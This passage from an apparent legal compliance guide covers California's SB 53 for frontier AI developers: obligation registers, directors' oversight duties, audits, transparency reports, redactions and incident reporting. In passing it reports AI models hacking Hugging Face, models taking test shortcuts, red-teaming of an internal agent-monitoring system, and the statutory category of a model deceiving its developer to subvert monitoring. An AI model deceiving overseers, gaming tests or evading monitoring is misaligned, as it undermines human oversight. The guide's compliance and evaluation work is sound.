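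The criticism is therefore strongest for the most expensive commitments, because enforcing a company's own promises cannot produce one that no company wants to make. Gallagher proposes a remedy modeled on accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could set minimum commitments for every developer, so that a company would no longer increase its legal risk by being the only one to make them.

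## Assigning responsibility and testing compliance

Before Alder can comply with its framework, its employees need to know who must do what, and by when. Companies in heavily regulated industries often record this in an obligation register, which lists each duty with its owner, trigger, deadline, and proof of completion.

The register for a real framework is long. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) identified 73 commitments in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and 41 in the test version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both counts include present-tense descriptions of what the company does, and a general counsel's register should include them too.

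### Turning a framework into a register

Suppose Alder's framework contains this passage:

> We test every frontier model for cyberattack skills before release and once each quarter while it remains available. Independent experts have at least four weeks to test each new frontier model before release. If a model completes half of our attack tasks, we limit access to its weights to named staff within 48 hours. Our safety committee decides in writing whether to release each model.

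These four sentences contain five duties. The last row of the register comes from SB 53 itself.

| Duty | Owner | Trigger | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new model for cyberattack skills | Head of evaluations | Research team proposes a model for release | Before the safety committee meets | Dated results naming the exact model version |
| Repeat the test on every available model | Head of evaluations | A new quarter begins | Last day of the quarter | Results for each model on the sales list |
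| Give outside experts four weeks | Head of external testing | A model is ready for outside testing | 28 full days before release | Experts' login records and report |
| Limit access to the weights | Head of security | A model completes half of the attack tasks | 48 hours | Access lists from before and after |
| Decide whether to release | Chair of the safety committee | All results are in | Before release | Signed decision with reasons |
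| Publish a changed framework and the justification | General counsel | Alder makes a material change | 30 days | Approval record and dated copy of the web page |

The first sentence needs two rows because a release triggers one test and the other runs on a schedule. Each owner is one person rather than a department, so that a specific person can be asked why a test is late. The duty to limit access involves both evaluations and security. If the evaluations team gets the result at 6 p.m. on a Friday, security has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to limit access, so someone in evaluations must be responsible for telling security immediately.

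Writing the register also exposes unclear promises while Alder can still fix them. For example, the passage leaves unclear whether a model's pre-release test also counts as its test for that quarter. Suppose Alder has three models available in the second quarter of 2027 and releases a fourth in July and a fifth in October. Alder must then run 10 repeat tests by the end of the year if pre-release tests count, or 12 if they don't. At four weeks of an engineer's time per test, the difference is eight weeks of work.

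Outside reviewers can use the same list. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests translating a framework into specific safeguards, or controls, and checking whether the company has each one in place. Alder can do this itself every quarter by choosing several completed rows at random and asking their owners for the proof. If an owner has to reconstruct a record from memory, the control has failed, even if the work was done.

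### Who does the work and who checks it

Researchers run the tests and report the results. Security staff protect the model weights and keep the access records. Lawyers maintain the register and decide what each sentence of the framework requires. Internal auditors check whether the other departments' controls work, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they check.

Few developers had described an internal audit function in their frameworks by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero for internal audit. A company might have internal auditors that its framework doesn't mention, but outsiders could not tell this from the framework.

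*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize ineffective practices. Few accountants, for example, can judge a test of a model's biological weapons skills. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) favors having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access to sensitive information.

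The team that wants to launch a model should not certify that the company has met its duties. Suppose Alder signs a contract with outside experts on June 1, gives them access to the model on June 10, and releases it on June 29. The product manager counts from the contract and certifies four weeks of outside testing, but the experts had access for only 19 days. The manager may believe the certificate is accurate, because people under deadline pressure tend to resolve doubts in favor of meeting the deadline. An auditor with no stake in the launch would have asked for the login records, which would show when the experts began using the model.

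Lawyers have a similar conflict when they check compliance with a clause they wrote. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's defense depended on its own reading of an ambiguous requirement. Having someone outside the legal department review such readings before a release is safer, though it may delay the release.

### What directors have to oversee

Delaware law governs the duties of directors of companies incorporated there, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Under *In re Caremark International Derivative Litigation* (1996), directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors illegally for referrals. The judge approved a modest settlement and called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in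 corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A plaintiff must show that the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not just careless.

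Plaintiffs have done better since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only food. In 2021 a lower court allowed similar claims against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

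*In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) is closer to the situation under SB 53. Clovis was testing a cancer drug under a protocol that specified which results counted, and shareholders alleged that the board ignored signs that managers were reporting better results than the protocol allowed. The court let the claim proceed. An AI developer's board could face a similar claim if it learned that managers were reporting test results in a way the framework did not permit.

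In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed shareholders' claims against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. The court noted that the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any cybersecurity law. Before SB 53, directors of an AI company that ignored its voluntary safety policy had a similar defense. That defense is much weaker now, because a large frontier developer that breaks its framework also breaks the law.

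Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company. They must ordinarily show that at least half of the directors (four on a board of seven) could not judge the claim impartially. They must then prove bad faith and show that it harmed the company. A $1 million penalty would rarely justify such a suit, but a disaster that cost the company billions might.

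Suppose Alder's board learns in July that the company has missed three cyberattack tests, asks for a hiring plan, and checks in September that the tests have resumed. A claim against the directors would almost certainly fail, even if Alder paid a penalty. But if four quarterly reports listed the same tests as overdue and the minutes recorded no discussion, the plaintiff would have evidence that the directors knew and did nothing. Directors who avoid receiving such reports to protect themselves also risk liability under *Marchand*.

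Directors also cannot treat the penalty as a cost of doing business, because knowingly choosing to break the law violates their duty of loyalty even if the company profits. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company's safety violations, a Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Alder's directors would violate this duty if they knowingly chose to skip a required test and pay a $1 million penalty because they expected $40 million from an early launch.

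Senior officers also have a duty of oversight, as a Delaware court held in a 2023 case involving McDonald's. The duty ordinarily covers the officer's own area, so a head of safety who sees repeated missed tests should report them to the chief executive or the board. A general counsel's area includes legal compliance, which in practice covers the whole register.

### What outside evaluators can see

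Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface much like the one customers use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this tells evaluators little about how the developer monitors its own AI agents or controls what those agents can access. For example, such testing can show that a model is able to attack a network, but not whether the developer would notice an attack from inside the company.

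Developers have begun to let outside evaluators examine their internal systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to its most capable internal models. In March 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

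After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant computer systems. The incident also produced so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their work is better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, but OpenAI still controlled much of what they saw.

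After these two visits, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting independent evaluators inside their companies. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the board. Under their proposal, the evaluator would control the text of the reports, and the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. A general counsel should settle the terms in a contract before the company publicizes the arrangement, because readers may take "independent evaluators have full access" literally.

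Reviewers with inside access can leak secrets, take up staff time, or make employees guarded in interviews. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording which files reviewers open and limiting each person's access. They also distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A company can pass a compliance review even if its framework commits it to very little.

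### Which laws require an audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit of compliance. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If a company with enough revenue starts its first frontier training run on December 1, 2027, its deadline is February 29, 2028.

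The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must assess the company's internal controls. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied" and explain every deviation. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A company that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

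An Illinois audit could help California's attorney general enforce SB 53. If Alder uses one framework in both states, its auditor might report that Alder missed two tests out of 60 but substantially complied. That is a good result in Illinois, but substantial compliance does not excuse a company under SB 53, and the published report would identify both failures. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028, which would give Alder time to fix its controls.

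The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, which is different from auditing the company. The requirement does not apply to models similar to ones already shown to be safe, or to companies that search early but cannot find a qualified evaluator.

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but do not require them to hire any. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI. The state must publish the criteria for approving auditors by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence,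 but it does not require developers to use them.

### Recommendations for California

On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer and 12 co-authors. They defend the law's basic bargain, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that government bodies can check. They argue that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. They consider SB 53 useful because it produces evidence for later laws.

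The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies decisions the state has to make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. If officials start to expect more detail, a company whose framework lacks it may have to add commitments quickly, so it should know from its register which ones its staff can keep.

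Three people who worked on the report have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' filings, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI. Their experience makes the report better informed, but it also means the report comes from inside the small field it describes.

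Eight days later, California's Government Operations Agency proposed going further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan under which the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The Carnegie proposal would mainly improve how companies' own promises are checked, while the agency's would have the state write some of the requirements. The agency's approach better addresses the complaint that a company can comply by promising little, but it depends on officials choosing good standards for a technology that changes every few months.

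### What studies of company disclosures have found

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI produced the most detailed comparison of frameworks. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider."

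Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. A company that combined the best existing provisions on each subject would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that developers could promise much more using provisions that already exist.

The scores measure what companies promise, not what they do, so a careful company that writes little scores lower than a careless one that writes well. The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its legal compliance framework, so the company's 34 percent score does not describe what California can enforce. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The study disclosed this, but it is still a reason to give G42's ranking less weight.

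Zhu studied 12 revisions that seven companies made to their frameworks. For eight of them, the company had published some account of what it changed. Zhu compared the old and new texts one commitment at a time, then checked whether a reader of the company's account would have learned about each change.

In their accounts, companies did not identify 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent) clearly enough for a reader to know which commitment had changed and in which direction. They gave no hint of 118 changes (30 percent). Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to identify these changes than ones that strengthened a commitment. For example, OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access," but its next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of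 the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

These figures are less certain than they look because Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the texts independently. The models often disagreed over whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly, which affects the 64 percent figure more than the 30 percent one. An unmentioned change doesn't prove concealment, because the people who write such accounts tend to describe a revision by theme. Still, companies announced improvements more readily than retreats in seven of the eight revisions.

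Alder can avoid the problem by publishing a marked-up copy of each new version, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions. The owner of the register can also use the marked-up copy to see which rows to change.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scoring of what developers reveal about their models, covers disclosures beyond frameworks. It reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall does not show that each company became more secretive.

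### What a reader can verify from outside

A customer or journalist with only public documents can catch contradictions between them, but can rarely establish what happened inside the company.

| Company's claim | What public documents can show | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| "Our framework meets SB 53" | Whether the text addresses all ten subjects | Whether staff follow it |
| "We tested this model before release" | Whether the company published results | Whether it tested the version it released |
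| "Outside experts tested it" | What the experts have published themselves | How long they had access and what they could not see |
| "The model is below our threshold" | Whether a published score is below a published limit | Whether staff left out worse results |
| "We protect our model weights" | Very little | Access records and attempts to break in |
| "We only clarified our framework" | How the old and new texts differ | Whether practice changed before the text did |

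xAI had published both its own limit and its model's score, so outsiders could see that the model had exceeded the limit. They could not settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute the same way, because it depended partly on an ability that OpenAI could not reliably measure.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use if the claims turn out to be false. That gives a general counsel good reason to be careful, but the record deters misleading claims only if someone eventually sees the internal facts. Stelling and colleagues note that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more than it reports or less. Until the Illinois audits begin, a hospital or bank that wants to know this about its AI supplier should ask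 for the outside evaluator's own report, including a description of what the evaluator was not allowed to see.

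## Checking a transparency report before release

Outsiders can verify little of what a transparency report contains, so the company has to catch its own errors. Researchers write a system card from dozens of test results while other staff are still changing the model, so an accurate statement can become wrong within days. Careful checking also gives the company evidence that its statements were reasonable, which it will need if it relies on SB 53's exception for honest mistakes.

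### What the report must contain

A reviewer should start by finding, in the draft system card, each item that the California Legislature requires.

| Required item | Who owes it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website and a way for people to contact it | Every frontier developer | Someone reads the messages |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | The exact day, for this version |
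| Languages and kinds of output | Every frontier developer | The product customers will get, not the research version |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | Agreement with the usage policy and contracts |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, with results | Large frontier developers | An entry for every such risk in the framework |
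| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers | Dates, access and what they could not test |
| Other steps taken under the framework for this model | Large frontier developers | The obligation register |

A developer below the revenue threshold must report only the items in the first four rows, which could fit on one page. The act's list for this basic report doesn't include information about the model's capabilities, although O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes the report as including it.

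Even the simple rows need checking. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives the release date of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "September 2026," and a company relying on such a table should add the day. The GPT-5.5 Instant card links to OpenAI's list of supported languages and its usage policy. A developer that links to other pages should save a copy of each on release day, because they may change.

### The missing risk tiers

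The summary of catastrophic risk assessments is the item most likely to cause a dispute, because anyone can compare it with the framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, which had made the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, accused OpenAI of leaving required assessments out of three system cards. OpenAI's compliance framework sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention these tiers.

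OpenAI had instead rated the models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. But OpenAI wrote in its compliance framework that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarize the result in the card. If it did not, it may have failed to follow its compliance framework.

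OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It has a reasonable argument, because the act requires a summary and does not mention tiers, and the framework promises tiers only "where appropriate and practicable." It could also point to related results, such as the finding in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which the compliance framework treats as one source of loss of control.

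Still, readers should not have to assemble a risk assessment from scattered test results. OpenAI could probably have prevented the accusation with a short table listing each risk in its framework, the tier it assigned and the section containing the evidence.

### When the report is due

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. A limited preview counts as deployment if outsiders can use the model for their own work, even if only 30 customers have access. OpenAI issued a card for the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026 and said in it that an updated version would follow when the models became generally available.

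The act requires only summaries at release, so fuller documents can come later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk five days later, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Such a delay is lawful if the card summarizes the assessment and its result at release. If the developer only promises a later assessment in the card, the transparency report is incomplete on release day.

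Alder, the hypothetical developer that must give outside experts four weeks for testing, plans to open a customer preview on October 18, 2027. It sets its schedule by working backward from that date.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 13 | Researchers fix the version they intend to release; outside experts start testing; writers begin the card |
| September 27 | Legal staff number every factual sentence in the first draft and assign each one to an expert |
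| October 8 | Experts return each sentence with its test record or a correction |
| October 11 | Outside experts, after 28 full days, report their findings |
| October 13 | General counsel settles the redactions and the final text |
| October 15 | Safety committee decides whether to release; engineers confirm that the model on the servers is the tested one |
| October 18 | Alder publishes the card, then opens the preview |
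| October 25 | Alder updates the card and releases the model generally |

If the researchers retrain the model on October 6 to fix a flaw, the September results describe a different model. Alder can repeat the affected tests, which may delay the preview, or state in the card that the results come from an earlier version and explain why it expects them to still hold. It should also check whether its promise of four weeks of outside testing applies to the retrained version.

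### Deciding when an update needs a new report

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. SB 53 does not define the phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies, and to follow that rule.

A sensible rule is to publish a new report when the risk findings in the last one would no longer be true of the updated model. Alder's framework requires a new report if an update raises any catastrophic risk score by at least five percentage points, weakens a safeguard, or lets the model act in a new way, such as by controlling a computer.

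| Update | New report? |
|---|---|
| Training for a friendlier tone leaves every risk score unchanged | No |
| Training on code raises the cyberattack score from 31 to 38 percent | Yes |
| Three monthly updates each add two points to the same score | Yes, at the third |
| A new mode makes 16 attempts at each task and picks the best | Only if tests show a rise of five points |

The third row works only if Alder compares each update with the last version that had a report. If Alder compared each update only with the one before, it could double a model's score over a year or two without having to publish a report.

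The new mode is a harder case because the model weights have not changed. The act defines a frontier model by its training, so a developer can argue that it has not modified the model. But customers use the whole system, and extra attempts can make that system more capable.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026 with a system card covering only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author criticized the omission in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). After readers objected, the two added a correction saying that Pro was probably the same model using more computing power for each answer, and that earlier Pro versions had also lacked their own cards. They found no public evidence of separate safety tests for Pro, though OpenAI may have run some internally.

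OpenAI had handled this better in its original GPT-5 card. It explained that results for the ordinary model were strong proxies for the Pro version, but it tested Pro separately on biology because the ordinary model was already near the High threshold. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) again explained how the two versions were related and said it tested Pro separately where the Pro setting could materially affect the risks. A short explanation like this tells readers which version the results describe.

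A short supplement to the existing card is enough for a modest update if the two documents together contain every required item. For example, Anthropic published an addendum in 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for earlier models. A writer who uses that phrase should list the differences, because readers can't otherwise tell which measures changed.

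The supplement has to be ready by the time the modified model is deployed. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, but did not publish its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until October 27. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the update had little to do with catastrophic risk. The same 24-day gap would violate SB 53 today if the modification were substantial.

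### Checking each claim

Legal staff should mark every factual claim in the draft, including those in captions, chart labels and footnotes. Each claim needs a record of who ran the test, when, on which model version and with what settings. For example, "The model scored below our biological risk threshold" needs the score, the threshold and evidence that the test measured what the framework requires.

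Engineers can confirm the version by calculating a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model file. They record the hash when testing begins and, before release, compare it with the hash of the model on the servers. Matching hashes show only that the weights are the same, so the reviewer must also compare the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model, any of which can change its behavior.

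Published corrections show how easily such details go wrong. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected several charts that had used the name Mythos, and changed the reported setting at which the model did best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort." In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a correction six days after publication changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget." Neither correction seems to concern catastrophic risk. But in a test of whether a model could design a pathogen, whether the result was reassuring could depend on whether the token budget was limited.

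Each record should also list the test's limits, and the card should include any that would change a reader's understanding. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it tested safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and capabilities at the highest. Without that explanation, readers might assume one version of the model produced both sets of results.

If Alder wants to claim that its new model gives half as many dangerous answers as its last one, it should run both models through the same test and keep a record of both results. OpenAI warned in the same card that its new scores were generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because tests and grading methods change.

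A named expert who understands the test should then confirm the exact sentence, including what it implies. If a lawyer or press officer later edits the sentence, it has to go back to the expert, because a small edit can change the claim. For example, changing "the model did not escape in our tests" to "the model does not escape" turns a test result into a promise about the model's behavior.

### How test conditions change the claim

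Suppose Alder writes 400 requests for help in making a biological weapon. Biologists read the answers and count those that would give real help.

| Conditions | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, one attempt at each request | 4 of 400 | 1 percent |
| Safeguards on, ten attempts at each request | At least one answer for 36 of 400 | 9 percent |
| Safeguards off, one attempt at each request | 48 of 400 | 12 percent |

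The first draft of the card contains the sentence "Our safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous biology requests." Alder can cite the first row as evidence, but the sentence still has several problems.

Attributing the full 99 percent to the safeguards overstates their effect, because that figure measures the model and safeguards together. Without safeguards, the model already refused 352 of the 400 requests and answered 48. If the four dangerous answers that got through were among those 48, the safeguards stopped 44 of the 48, or about 92 percent.

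The failure rate in a sample can also differ from the true rate by chance. With four failures in 400 requests, a standard 95 percent confidence interval puts the true rate for similar requests between about 0.3 and 2.5 percent. If Alder had seen one failure in 100, the measured rate would still be 1 percent, but the upper end of the interval would exceed 5 percent. Even with no failures, the true rate could be nearly 10 percent after 30 requests, or about 1 percent after 300.

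Repeated attempts matter more, because a person who wants a weapon will not stop after one refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may never work, so Alder should measure the success rate over repeated attempts instead of calculating it.

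Finally, the sentence is false for anyone who uses the model without the safeguards. If Alder turns them off for approved research laboratories, the third row describes what those laboratories can get. An honest version takes more space:

> We tested the model on 400 biological weapons requests. With its safeguards on, it gave a dangerous answer to 4 when we tried each request once, and to 36 when we tried each ten times. Without the safeguards, which we turn off for some approved laboratories, it gave a dangerous answer to 48 on the first attempt. All the requests were single messages in English. We did not test longer conversations.

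A company can honestly publish a precise figure if it states the basis. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. It said it had extrapolated from conversations with an earlier model and left out its other protections. At that rate, a billion outputs would include about 466,000 violations, so readers need to know that the figure excludes those protections.

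Tests of dangerous abilities are likely to understate what a model can do. A model that fails a task may succeed later with better instructions or tools. OpenAI therefore wrote in its compliance framework that it treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. A company whose model fails a test can write that the model "did not complete the attack in 50 attempts," but should not write that it "cannot" complete the attack.

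Scoring rules can matter as much as any of these conditions. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026) reports that METR measured the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete as 11.3 hours if the model's shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A card that gave only the lower figure would conceal that difference.

### Blog posts, interviews and sales material

SB 53's ban on misleading statements extends beyond the transparency report, so the company should base everything else it publishes about the model's safety on the checked sentences. OpenAI's launch overview for GPT-6 Astra does this, repeating claims from the OpenAI system card almost word for word. Both documents include a heading that calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios," and the text below it compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a salesperson copied only "significantly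 safer" onto a slide, a customer might think it meant safer than competitors' models.

Executives also simplify safety claims when they speak publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to hit the High category for cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI had said only that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. Altman's version made the model sound more dangerous, so it is unlikely to have created liability, but an equally small simplification that made a model sound safer could. Before interviews, the general counsel can give executives one page of checked claims with their limits, and afterward someone should compare the transcript with it.

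Press officers also make statements about compliance. During the dispute over that model, OpenAI told Fortune that it had "completed our full testing and governance process." The company should use the word "full" only after someone has checked every row of the obligation register for that release.

Before a company publishes a figure in a transparency report, it should be able to say what the figure covers and whether it leaves anything out. After Anthropic reported three security incidents and a review of 141,006 test runs, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, asked which period, models and kinds of test the review had covered. It also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been no other incidents. Investor materials need the same check and must also comply with securities law.

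### What the company may redact

A redaction must be necessary for one of the reasons listed in SB 53, such as protecting trade secrets or complying with federal or state law. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment or meeting a duty under European law. It also does not include honoring a confidentiality agreement with an outside evaluator, so contracts with evaluators should allow the company to publish what SB 53 requires.

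Some companies have used a wider standard for redactions in voluntary reports. In a 2025 pilot report on risks from its models, Anthropic removed commercially sensitive information when the public benefit of publishing it was too small to justify the harm. Under SB 53, the company would have to show that such information was a trade secret. In California, this means that the information has economic value because others do not know it and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

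The required description of each redaction can be short. Alder's experts found a set of messages that defeated its safeguards. Alder can remove the messages and write this in their place:

> We removed 140 words quoting messages that defeated our safeguards, because publishing them would help people misuse the model. The messages worked on 12 of 20 dangerous requests.

If Alder also removed the second sentence, it would hide how badly the safeguards had failed without making anyone safer. A less detailed account is often better than none. In August 2026, Anthropic used one of its own models to critique a draft risk report. One criticism was that the company had removed an entire incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

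Showing the full text to an outsider is a useful check. Anthropic gave METR everything it had removed from the 2025 pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that METR had seen but readers of the public version had not.

SB 53 does not specify when the five-year period for keeping unredacted information begins, so Alder should keep the full text of its October 18, 2027 card until at least October 18, 2032, and longer if the redacted version stays online. If Alder republishes the card with different redactions, it should keep the full text of both versions.

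### Correcting a published report

A useful correction gives the old text, the new text, the date and the reason. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, Anthropic lowered a score on a web research test from 74.72 to 74.01 percent after a better detection method found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic also disclosed that it had marked those answers wrong instead of repeating the test.

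Anthropic made a more serious correction in August 2026. In a report that February, it had rated the risk from its models as very low. It later discovered that its filters against biological weapons requests had not been running on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, The Next Web reported. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised the February rating to low.

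The February report did not cover those platforms, so checking its sentences might not have exposed the error. Reviewers need a separate list of every route people can use to reach the model, including customers, contractors, employees and outside testers, with evidence that each safeguard works on each route. A company that adds a route after release should repeat the check. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 card on April 24, 2026, to describe the safeguards for developers who connect their own software to the model.

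A correction does not erase an earlier violation, but leaving a known error online is worse. If the corrected result would have changed the decision to release the model, the safety committee should meet again before the company edits the page. The company also has to correct the same claim in its sales slides and blog posts.

### Signs that the review was only formal

Every reviewer can sign off on a report without checking much of it. If eight people approve 240 factual sentences in a 90-minute meeting, they spend about 22 seconds on each. Approvals dated before the final training run are another warning sign, because the experts cannot have confirmed results for a model that did not yet exist. Test descriptions copied from the previous card with only the model's name changed are also a warning sign.

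A real review usually changes the text. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report, one covering the report as first received and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the differences in an appendix. A general counsel should be able to produce similar evidence from the company's own review, such as a claim that an expert narrowed, a test that staff repeated or a result that the marketing team wanted to leave out. If the first draft and the published card differ only in punctuation, the experts probably signed without opening the test records.

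## Deciding what to report to the state and when

A transparency report describes a model at release. If the model hurts someone after release, or gets out of control inside the company before release, the developer may have to tell a government within days or even hours. The general counsel often has to decide before the facts are clear whether the event is a critical safety incident.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

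The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in section 22757.11(d):

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

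Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury, but a single injury, such as a broken wrist, would be enough. Harm from a catastrophic risk can be property damage alone, but the risk must then involve more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model is reportable even if it harms nobody, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

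SB 53 does not require Alder, the hypothetical developer, to report the theft of weights that cost it $2 billion to train if nobody gets hurt. The Labor Code's slightly different definition, which applies to employee protections, does include stolen weights that lead only to property damage, but staff should not use it to decide what to report.

The New York State Legislature adopted the same four categories. In both states, members of the public can also report incidents. California takes these reports through the same online portal that developers use, according to the state Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state may therefore learn of an incident from a customer even if the company doesn't report it.

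### Deadlines and what starts them

| Where | Deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
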